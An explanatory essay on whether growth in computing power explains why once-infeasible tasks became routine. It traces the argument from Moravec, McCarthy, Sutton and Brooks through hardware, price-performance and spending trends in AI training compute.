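# Does the growth of computing power explain why infeasible tasks became routine?

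## What makes a task infeasible, and then routine

Computing power, or compute, is the number of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a computer performs. People count it per second to measure a machine's speed, or in total to measure the size of a job. For several decades, the speed that a dollar buys has grown exponentially, which means that the time it takes to double (the doubling time) has stayed roughly the same. People often call this growth Moore's law, although strictly that is the narrower observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. During the same decades, computers took over tasks that well-informed people had called impossible for them, such as translating a newspaper article or picking one face out of millions.

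A popular explanation is that these tasks needed more computing power than anyone had, and that people who called them impossible were judging by the machines they had. The roboticist Hans Moravec is the best-known defender of this view. Whether it is right affects how to forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do. If the tasks became feasible mainly because computing power grew, a forecaster can start from the trend in hardware and should distrust any claim of impossibility based on present machines. If they became feasible mainly because somebody found a new method or collected new data, the hardware trend is a much poorer guide, because discoveries don't come at regular intervals.

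### Three meanings of "infeasible"

Some tasks are impossible in principle. David Hilbert believed that every mathematical problem could be solved by some procedure. In the 1930s Gödel, Turing and Church showed that this is false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts. In the standard example, Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. A faster computer would not help, because the result holds even for a machine with unlimited time.

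A task can also be infeasible on any machine, however fast, because nobody knows a procedure for it. People recognise a friend's face at a glance but cannot write down how, so a programmer in the 1950s had no instructions for a faster machine to run.

The remaining tasks are infeasible in practice because the known methods are too slow or too expensive to run on the machines available. For example, one can split a large number into its prime factors by trying every smaller number as a divisor, and the procedure is certain to finish. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives examples of numbers of about 400 decimal digits that nobody would be likely to factor, even with all existing equipment and algorithms. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies such limits, defines feasibility by how fast the work grows as the input gets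 longer. Infeasibility "in practice" is a looser notion that depends on the machines of the time. Better machines alone can turn a job of fixed size from hopeless to easy in two decades.

Solving checkers was infeasible in the 1990s but had been done by 2007. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and in 1989 a group at the University of Alberta set out to establish what happens when neither side makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes how the group worked backwards from the end of the game and by 1996 had the value of every position with eight pieces or fewer. They then stopped. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007), Schaeffer suspended the project because processors and memory were not up to it, so the obstacle was hardware rather than method. The group started again in 2001 because computers had improved so much,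 and the databases that had taken seven years now took a month. By 2007 they had a proof that perfect play ends in a draw.

The line between lacking a method and lacking a fast enough machine is less clear than these examples suggest. Many tasks can be attempted by brute force, which means trying or counting very many cases with little built-in knowledge of the subject, and more speed can make it practical. Early AI researchers tried to make game programs imitate human players and struggled to capture what the players knew, whereas the program behind the checkers proof relied almost entirely on search. So someone who says "we have no idea how to do this" may mean that the only known method is far too slow, and much of the dispute over computing power is about how many tasks were like that.

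### What "routine" means

A task is routine when repeating it costs so little that no one has to decide whether to spend the money, when the result is right often enough that people act on it without redoing the work, and when anyone who wants it done can get it done. A laboratory demonstration achieved at great expense shows that a task is feasible, but it may meet none of these conditions.

Systems that learn from data need computation for both training and use. Training compute is the total number of operations used to fit a model to its data, and a developer needs it once per model. Inference compute is the amount needed each time someone uses the finished model. A task can become routine even if training takes a lot of compute, provided that inference takes little. The checkers proof is similar in that it took eighteen years to produce, but Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the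 recomputation for a single query takes about two minutes. Faster hardware directly reduces the time needed for both training and inference. Its effect on reliability is indirect, and for learning systems researchers describe it with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, size or data.

### An accounting identity

Four factors determine how much useful computation a project can bring to a task:

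**effective compute = price-performance × money spent × running time × algorithmic efficiency**

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. Multiplying it by the dollars spent and the seconds the machine runs gives physical compute, the total number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency is a number without units, set to 1 in a reference year. If a later method reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, its efficiency is 10, and adopting it helps a project as much as having ten times the hardware. Such improvement is called algorithmic progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) similarly divides effective compute into Moore's law, increased spending together with parallelisation, and better algorithms.

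The factors can substitute for one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates that the two-week run that trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take under two hours on Colossus, a supercomputer owned by the company xAI. The number of operations is the same, but the running time falls by a factor of more than 160 because Colossus has better chips and far more of them. Price-performance and spending have both risen.

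The identity does not include data, which is a separate input. A faster chip does not produce translated sentences or labelled photographs, and a learning system without examples has nothing to learn from, however many operations it can perform. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) therefore measures "effective data" separately, with its own growth rate. Data and computing power still interact, because a larger training set takes more operations to process.

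The identity is useful for bookkeeping, but it leaves out some important distinctions. Money buys more machines, but more machines help only if the job divides into parts that can run side by side. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists ignoring this difference between serial and parallel computation as one weakness of effective compute. It adds that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for known capabilities faster than they make new ones possible. If no system can yet do a task, we have no earlier operation count to compare with and algorithmic efficiency is undefined, so the identity fits tasks that are infeasible in practice much better than tasks that lack a method.

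The factors are also not independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with an older design, the LSTM, and with its successor, the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The gain from the new design therefore depended on how much compute its user had, so it is awkward to express as a single number beside the other factors.

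### Doubling, and when to wait

Suppose that a job would take 100 years on today's machine, and that the speed available for the same money doubles every two years. One hundred years is about 36,500 days, and fifteen doublings multiply speed by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The job then takes a little over a day, and the wait for such a machine is 30 years. The intermediate values are less familiar:

| Years from now | Doublings | Time the job takes |
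|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 years |
| 10 | 5 | 3.1 years |
| 20 | 10 | 36 days |
| 30 | 15 | 27 hours |
| 40 | 20 | 50 minutes |

An observer in year 0 who imagines machines ten or even a hundred times better will still call the job hopeless or at best a curiosity. People tend to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. If the job can run in parallel, a budget ten times as large shortens the wait by only 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years.

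It follows that starting at once is sometimes a mistake, because a later starter with a faster machine will finish first. Five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out the rule, half in jest. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed a fixed budget, one purchase of hardware, and a price-performance that doubles every 18 months. Let N be the number of months that the job would take on a machine bought today. Someone who waits s months before buying finishes after

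T(s) = s + N · 2^(−s/18) months.

The first term is the delay and the second is the shortened run. Waiting one more month is worthwhile as long as it takes more than a month off the run. Setting the derivative of T to zero shows that waiting stops helping once the run has shrunk to 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. Any job that would take less than 26 months therefore finishes soonest if it starts now. For a longer job, the best delay is 26 × ln(N/26) months, after which the run takes 26 months whatever the job's original size. In the astronomers' example, a job of 41.2 months is best delayed by a year, and it then finishes about three months sooner than if it had started at once.

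With a doubling time of two years, the threshold rises to about 35 months. The 100-year job should then start after a little over ten years and run for nearly three, finishing in year 13. It would shrink to a day's work seventeen years later, and that gap is a fair estimate of how long a feasible task takes to become routine.

The rule assumes that Moore's law will continue. *Simulations* (2012), a guide to the pitfalls of computer simulation in physics, uses the same arithmetic but warns that the law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The rule also ignores the value of an early answer, and a project that can move half-finished work to newer machines has less reason to wait.

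AI developers face a version of the same choice. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) considered a developer who must finish training a model by a fixed date and wants the most computation for the money. If price-performance grows at a continuous yearly rate g, the best run lasts 1/g years, which is the same threshold as the astronomers'. Hardware progress alone gave a limit of about three and a half years. The limit fell to 1.2 years when they included better algorithms, which also benefit developers who start later. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with faster algorithmic progress and got about nine months. The limit matters because longer runs had supplied roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and developers cannot keep raising the running-time factor in the identity for long.

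A puzzle set in 1999 became an unplanned test of these ideas. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted a problem that would take 35 years to solve, to keep a time capsule shut for that long. He chose a chain of about 80 trillion squarings in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra machines don't help and only a faster one does. Rivest (2019) illustrates this in his slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, by asking, "Can two women have a baby in 4.5 months?" In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest recalls that a 1999 computer could do about 3,000 squarings a second. At that rate the chain would have taken about 840 years. He arrived at 35 by assuming that the solver would keep moving to faster chips, with speed rising 22% a year until 2012 and 7.5% a year after that.

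Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in April 2019, fifteen years early, after little more than three years of computing on an ordinary desktop processor. He had told almost nobody, and Wired's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* (2019) quotes his reason, that a rival "could have used a more powerful CPU to overtake me". A second team nearly did overtake him, having started that March with a specially configured chip that needed only two months.

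Fabrot's pace was roughly 260 times the 1999 rate, whereas Rivest's assumptions allowed for less than 20 times by the year Fabrot was under way. Part of the difference came from software, since Fabrot replaced Rivest's Java program with a fast arithmetic library written in C. The second team achieved a further gain, about tenfold over a software approach according to The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* (2019). That gain came from a better algorithm and special hardware together, and the tenfold figure does not separate their effects. Even when a job consists of one repeated operation, it is hard to tell afterwards how much the machines contributed.

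### Three senses of "explains"

The claim that computing power explains why a task became routine can mean at least three things. It can mean that the task would not have become feasible when it did without growth in computing power. It can mean that computing power accounts for some share of the measured improvement, with algorithms and data accounting for the rest. Or it can mean that the change came in one decade rather than another because that was when machines became fast enough.

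Growth in computing power can be necessary for a task and supply most of the improvement without determining when the task becomes feasible. Suppose a task needs a million times more effective compute than anyone has in year 0, which is about twenty doublings. Hardware doubles every two years, and at some point a researcher finds a method that cuts the work by a factor of 1,000, worth about ten doublings. If the discovery comes in year 3, the task becomes feasible in year 20, when hardware has supplied the other ten doublings. Growth in computing power was necessary, contributed half the improvement (counted in doublings), and determined the date. If the discovery comes in year 30 instead, hardware has doubled fifteen times by then. Its growth is still necessary, and its share of the total improvement rises to 60%. But the machines had been fast enough for the new method since year 20, so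 the discovery determined the date.

It is hard to divide the credit between hardware and methods in any case. In the first history, their gains multiply, so removing either the faster hardware or the better method would lose about 99.9% of the improvement, and one could credit each with nearly all of it. Counting in doublings avoids this problem but leaves the choice of baseline open. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and nonexistent against another.

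Checkers shows how much the answer depends on that choice. The proof required evaluating only about 10¹⁴ of the 5 × 10²⁰ positions, which reduced the work by a factor of about five million, or 22 doublings. The speed-up that cut seven years to a month amounts to between six and seven doublings. On those figures, clever search did far more than hardware, although better hardware brought Schaeffer back to the problem in 2001. But the comparison overstates the contribution of search, because nobody would have tried to examine every position. Alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the result, was already standard in game programs when the project began. Measured from that baseline, the contribution of new methods would be much smaller.

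## The argument that computing power was the missing ingredient

Hans Moravec, a Stanford student who had been trying to make a computer see in stereo, argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that the results of AI research were "embarrassingly sparse" because computers were about a million times too weak. He argued that this shortage of computing power had pushed researchers towards the wrong problems, and that falling prices could end it within ten years.

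### A factor of a million

Moravec began his argument with animals. Some octopuses, birds and mammals can solve unfamiliar problems, and their intelligence evolved largely independently. One octopus, for example, worked out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl to get the lobster inside. Moravec reasoned that if evolution had produced clever behaviour several times by trial and error, engineers should be able to produce it too. He thought the species nearest to humans in intelligence all had nervous systems of about a hundred billion cells, compared with about a million in a bee.

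Moravec used vision to compare brains with computers, because physiologists had worked out what the first layers of nerve cells behind the eye do. They apply simple operations to the whole image, such as picking out edges. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated the image as a million points. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that this part of the brain applies a thousand such operations to each image. The eye takes in about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations per second, each on a million points.

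Stanford's computer was a PDP-10, a mainframe that many users shared. Even with carefully hand-written code, it took at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million-point picture is about sixteen times as large and would take 160 seconds. The gap is therefore

**10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million.**

Moravec then accepted that a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture, which cut the gap by a factor of roughly ten, to 100,000 PDP-10s. A separate estimate for the whole brain, based on 40 billion nerve cells that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, brought the figure back to about a million. Both estimates depend on bold assumptions. For vision, he assumed that the deeper layers work as intensively as the retina, and for the brain, that a nerve cell is a simple switch.

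Moravec thought a gap of this size distorted research as well as slowing it. Researchers who lacked the computing power to run demanding methods spent years looking for less demanding ones, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". They also could not compare demanding methods by experiment. His analogy was flight, where engineers refined the aerodynamics after they had engines strong enough to get a poor aeroplane off the ground. He accused his colleagues of keeping quiet about the shortage for fear of losing their funding, and of snobbery, because they wanted to discover laws of intelligence as physicists discover laws of nature.

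Moravec based his forecast on prices. The cost of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years since about 1950. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, because of the new market for microprocessors, and tenfold in the five after that. He estimated that a million dollars would already buy a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and that in ten years it would buy the equivalent of a million such computers. Much of the essay is a design for connecting them so that they can share the work.

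### McCarthy's test

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He suspected that the computers they already had would be enough if programmed well. Moravec later recalled McCarthy joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. But McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

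Moravec and McCarthy disagreed most sharply about Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known, and were impractical only because the machines were not powerful enough. McCarthy called this "simply false". In his view, then, most AI problems were infeasible because no one had found a method for solving them.

McCarthy also proposed a way to test this. The factor of a million matters for a robot that has to see as fast as a person, but a single photograph can be processed slowly. On Moravec's estimates, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, for a total of 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The KL-10, a faster model, would take about nine hours. McCarthy concluded that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, somebody should be able to demonstrate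 it.

This is a valid test because a correct procedure gives the same answer on a slow machine, only later. If nobody can write a program that would use those two days well, the program is what is missing. Some of Moravec's own later evidence favours McCarthy. By 1998 he could cite programs that found three-dimensional objects in clutter in about an hour at 10 MIPS (million instructions per second). A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so the same work would have taken it ten hours or a little more. With enough memory, the laboratory could have run such a program overnight in 1976.

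But the test counts only against the claim that the methods were already known, not against Moravec's other claim, that faster machines would help people find methods. If each attempt takes two days, a programmer who needs a thousand attempts will wait five years for the results. A program that has to learn from a million pictures, at two days per picture, would need about 5,000 years. Moravec made a similar point in 1998, when he wrote that "research careers are too short" for much more elaborate experiments of this kind.

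### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By Moravec's account in the 1976 essay, computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, a factor of 10,000 in two decades, yet the field had made little progress. This was awkward for his argument, and at the time he could only answer that the machines were still far too weak. He gave a better explanation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), where he claimed that AI programs had never received the improvement. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers grew 100,000-fold, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

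Budgets had shrunk as fast as computers improved. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) traces the decline from million-dollar machines in the 1970s to $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later, all running at about 1 MIPS. By 1990 that speed cost $1,000, and nobody had a reason to buy anything slower. From then on, the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read printed text and transcribe speech, and robots drove across the country.

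Chess was the main exception to the stall, because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for publicity. Programs improved steadily for four decades, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec credits "a handful of good ideas" and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

Moravec's best evidence is the contrast between chess and the rest of AI, because it comes close to comparing a group that got more computing power with one that didn't. But the groups differed in other ways. Chess has fixed rules, and programmers knew from the start how to play it by search, so extra speed was bound to help. The successes of the 1990s also needed more than speed. For example, Sphinx II, a speech program that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, had learned from hundreds of hours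 of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

Moravec also revised his estimate of the brain's power. A computer needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, which comes to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated the brain's power at 100 million MIPS. He cited Deep Blue as support because it played chess at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate. That figure would fit his estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, and a different fraction would have fitted a different estimate just as well.

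### The median machine or the largest

In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace of progress. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up progress by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the largest machine that any researcher had, Moravec needed to show how large that was between 1960 and 1990, and he had not. Hanson also suspected a selection effect. Progress had tracked hardware in chess, speech and handwriting, but many AI researchers avoided those fields because they thought speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to follow hardware.

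Moravec answered that AI researchers had never been able to afford a supercomputer, and that the special machines they did get were hard to use. He spent part of 1992 trying to fit his robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. Giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have multiplied each remaining group's computing power by a hundred, which he equated with about seven years of hardware progress. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the remaining groups would still have ten times their earlier power, so by Moravec's logic the plan should go ahead.

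Moravec used a small model. He supposed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that a workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations then have enough power in year 20, while ten researchers with their own supercomputers have it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that the ten would succeed, because they could not do enough trial and error in that time, and luck "depends on having enough lottery tickets".

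This was a large concession because it makes the number of people trying things a second input. Computing power is then what Moravec called the "pacing factor" only while enough people are trying. Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for how successful trials depend on both researchers and machines. Without some penalty for hiring many people at once, he noted, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. This is the same calculation as the Arizona astronomers' rule for delaying a long job, with the number of researchers added.

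### How the dates turned out

Moravec has described how his forecasts changed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), and Grace (2015) reports a later revision.

| Forecast made | Power thought necessary (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about a million PDP-10s | about $1 million of processors | about 1986 |
| Late 1970s | about 1 trillion | a supercomputer, with an effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories | late 1990s |
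| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | a home computer | before 2030 |
| 2009 | not restated | a home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

Moravec's 1976 forecast was far too optimistic. It implied that $1,000 would buy nearly 1,000 MIPS by 1986, but in his later figures $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, and AI programs had reached only 500 MIPS by 1998. He overestimated the starting point as well as the rate of growth, pricing a PDP-10's worth of microprocessors at $1,000 about fourteen years before a machine that powerful sold for that price.

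The 1998 forecast has not yet reached its deadline, but the yearly doubling that Moravec saw at the time did not last. A personal computer had a little over 100 MIPS in 1997 and, by the figure Grace quotes, about 10,000 in 2009, which is a doubling every 1.8 years. Yearly doubling would have given about 400,000 MIPS by 2009. At the slower rate, a home computer would reach 100 million MIPS in about 2033, which is within Moravec's revised range.

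All these dates are for hardware, which could arrive on schedule without leading to intelligence. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) mentions that Virginia Tech had just connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. By his mid-1980s estimate, that was enough to match a whole brain, but nobody made the machine think. McCarthy could have taken this as confirmation. Moravec had an answer, since nobody in robotics could use such machines and he had by then raised his estimate tenfold. The estimate is so uncertain that almost any outcome fits it. In the commentary on the 1998 paper, Anders Sandberg counted connections in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. With hardware doubling every year, even that disagreement shifts the date by only seven years.

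### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, who works on programs that learn by trial and reward, made the argument by comparing methods with one another, which requires no estimate of the brain. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argues that researchers usually work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of the subject into a program. This helps at once but later stops helping. Over a period slightly longer than a typical project, computing becomes much cheaper, and a general method that can use the extra power overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that keep improving with more computing power, and draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

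Sutton does not claim that computing power was enough. Success at Go came twenty years after chess and depended on programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. On speech recognition, he writes that computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". McCarthy would have wanted to know how long it took to find that means. Sutton's lesson is mainly about which methods win once computing is cheap, and it could be true even if new ideas determined when each success came.

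The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that human ingenuity was still needed, only in a different place. The networks that label photographs work well because their designers built in the assumption that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the frame. A network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. Networks also still lacked other knowledge. One trained for driving mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although any person knows that stop signs are red. People also have to design each network and label its training examples, which Brooks counts as another way of building in knowledge.

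Sutton and Brooks disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest, because Sutton had already allowed that vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions. Brooks wants to count the total cost of a solution, including the human work and the electricity. That is a fair way to choose between methods, but it doesn't explain what held the field back before. His more damaging objection concerns Sutton's "ultimate reason", the falling price of computation. Brooks reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. If they were right, researchers could no longer count on cheaper computation to make a general method work.

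*Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025), a comic year-end letter by a researcher who evaluates AI systems, calls this argument the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay. Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing vision networks by hand, and he was shocked in early 2021 when a simple system with far more training compute beat them. He now ranks Moravec's claim that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware among the most consequential sentences in the literature.

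Albanie's experience is what Sutton would have predicted, and it carries some weight because it went against Albanie's own work. He also cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that the length of software task the best model completes half the time rose from about five minutes in early 2024 to almost five hours in late 2025. But methods and spending changed over that period as well as chips, so the rise cannot show how much computing power contributed. Albanie's account of Moravec leaves out McCarthy's reply and the missed date of 1986. Benzon (2026) argues in a blog post about the letter, *The compute theory of everything*, that computing power is necessary but not sufficient, because the design of language models limits them. His position is close to McCarthy's, but he doesn't offer a comparable test.

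### Predictions that differ

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that more computing power helps, so evidence that it helps cannot decide between the two sides. They disagree about what happens when a program from one period runs on a machine from another. If Moravec was right about known brute-force methods, an old program should do well on a new machine without new ideas. If McCarthy was right, the old program should soon stop improving, while a good modern program should run acceptably on an old machine, or at least finish in a few days. Researchers have since tested the predictions about old programs by running them on new machines.

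Timing is harder to interpret. If computing power was the main constraint, researchers should solve a task soon after they can afford a fast enough machine, and unrelated tasks that need similar power should be solved at about the same time. If progress depended mainly on new ideas, the delay between a fast enough machine and the first success should vary widely, and may last decades. But an idea that appears just after machines become fast enough is consistent with both explanations, because the new machines may have let someone test it.

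Comparing groups that work at the same time avoids some of that difficulty. On Moravec's figures, a group with a hundred times the usual computing power should be about seven years ahead of its field, if it has enough people to try things. If McCarthy was right, the group with the better idea should lead, and other groups should catch up soon after reading about it, using the machines they already own. If hardware stopped improving for a decade and budgets then stopped growing too, Moravec would expect AI to stall as it did when researchers had 1 MIPS machines, whereas McCarthy would expect progress to continue at whatever rate people have ideas.

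## How computing power grew, and what could slow it

Brooks was partly right to warn that single chips were improving more slowly. Processor clock speeds almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, compared with the twofold yearly growth Moravec reported for the 1990s. Better chips account for part of the growth since 2010, but most of it came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

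### Smaller transistors and faster clocks

Chips compute by turning transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, on and off. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised the prediction, now known as Moore's law, to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has about 80 billion, which is 25 doublings in 51 years. About six of those doublings came from making the chip larger, since the H100 has nearly 70 times the area.

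Smaller transistors also switch faster, and for thirty years they did so without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to

**C × V² × f,**

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose that engineers shrink every length and the voltage by a factor k. Capacitance then falls by k and the square of the voltage by k², while the transistor can switch k times as fast. The power per transistor therefore falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors now fit on the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it gave them more transistors and higher speed at no cost in heat.

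Dennard scaling ended because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which it switches on. If lengths shrink by a factor of k while the voltage stays fixed, the fall in capacitance only cancels the rise in speed, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of k². A typical new generation of chips shrank lengths by a factor of about 1.4, so the heat per square millimetre would have doubled every generation.

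Manufacturers stopped raising processor clock speeds. Intel's processors had risen from 0.74 million cycles a second in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace they would now exceed 1,000 billion, but the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 billion. Tasks like Rivest's time-lock puzzle, in which each step needs the result of the one before, lost most of their yearly speed-up.

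### Parallel and specialised chips

Designers still had more transistors with every generation of chips, and they used them to build many processing units that work side by side. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed to calculate many pixels at once, turned out to suit neural networks, because most of a network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry of the result can be calculated without waiting for the others.

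Later AI chips include circuits that only multiply matrices. Developers also switched from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones, which need less circuitry and memory. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI chips at 16-bit arithmetic has risen by 36% a year, and that the new number formats and multiplication circuits provided further gains. These further gains may be harder to repeat, because numbers that are already down to 8 or 4 bits can't be shortened much more.

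Specialisation and higher spending together made the speed of AI supercomputers grow faster than that of other supercomputers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 AI systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that the speed of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. They compare this with growth of only 1.45-fold a year from 1994 to 2023 for the top machine on the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve equations with 64-bit numbers.

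### What a dollar buys

No single series covers the whole period on one measure, so the early rows below use figures from Moravec and Grace, and the later rows use figures from Epoch AI.

| Period | Comparison | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s to 1990 | Price of 1 MIPS, from $1 million to $1,000 | 1,000 times | 1.5 years |
| 1990 to 2009 | Speed of an inexpensive computer, from 1 to 10,000 MIPS | 10,000 times | 1.4 years |
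| 2016 to 2025 | Nvidia's P100 and GB300 chips, operations per dollar | 37 times | 1.7 years |
| 2023 to 2025 | Average AI chip sold, operations per dollar | 49% a year | 1.7 years |

The rows cannot be multiplied together because the first two ignore inflation and count instructions, whereas the last two use 2025 dollars and count operations weighted by the length of the numbers. But all of them show price-performance doubling roughly every year and a half to two years, and this rate has held for half a century even though the improvement came first from faster clocks and later from parallel chips. Epoch AI cites a slower estimate for GPUs, with speed doubling every 2.4 years between 2006 and 2017, but that estimate ignores price.

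Epoch AI produced the most recent figure by dividing the combined peak speed of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. The 90% confidence interval for the doubling time of speed per dollar is 1.4 to 2.3 years, but the trend rests on only twelve quarters. Until mid-2024, the speed a dollar bought grew just 6% per year, and a forecaster who fitted the trend then would have concluded that progress had almost stopped. After that, it about doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

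Price-performance also depends on profit margins. In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e chip gave 2.5 times as many operations per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Google pays only its manufacturing partners' prices, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Competition could therefore lower the price of computing without better engineering. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that purchase prices leave out electricity, cooling and buildings, so the full cost of an operation may fall more slowly than the price of the chip.

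### How much of the growth is money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, meaning the most advanced ones, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the two gives the contribution of better value for money:

**5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43 times a year,**

which is close to the 1.49 measured directly from chip sales. Over five years at these rates, a developer with a fixed budget would get about six times as much compute. Raising the budget 3.5-fold every year multiplies that by a further 525, for a total of about 3,100. Counted in doublings, spending supplied 78% of the growth.

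The share of growth in training compute that came from higher spending depends on uncertain cost estimates. Pilz and colleagues cite earlier work in which training costs rose 2.4-fold a year and training compute 4.2-fold, which would put the share at 61%. Either way, spending accounts for more than half of the growth.

One can also divide the growth by what developers did with the money. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the speed of each chip rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the training run 1.53-fold. In doublings, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth, more chips for two-fifths and longer runs for a third. (The three rates multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the measured growth of 4.2, because some models lack data on one factor or another.)

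Even the gains from faster chips came partly from higher spending. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 of 2016, but it costs 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation. About a third of the doublings in speed between the two came from spending more per chip.

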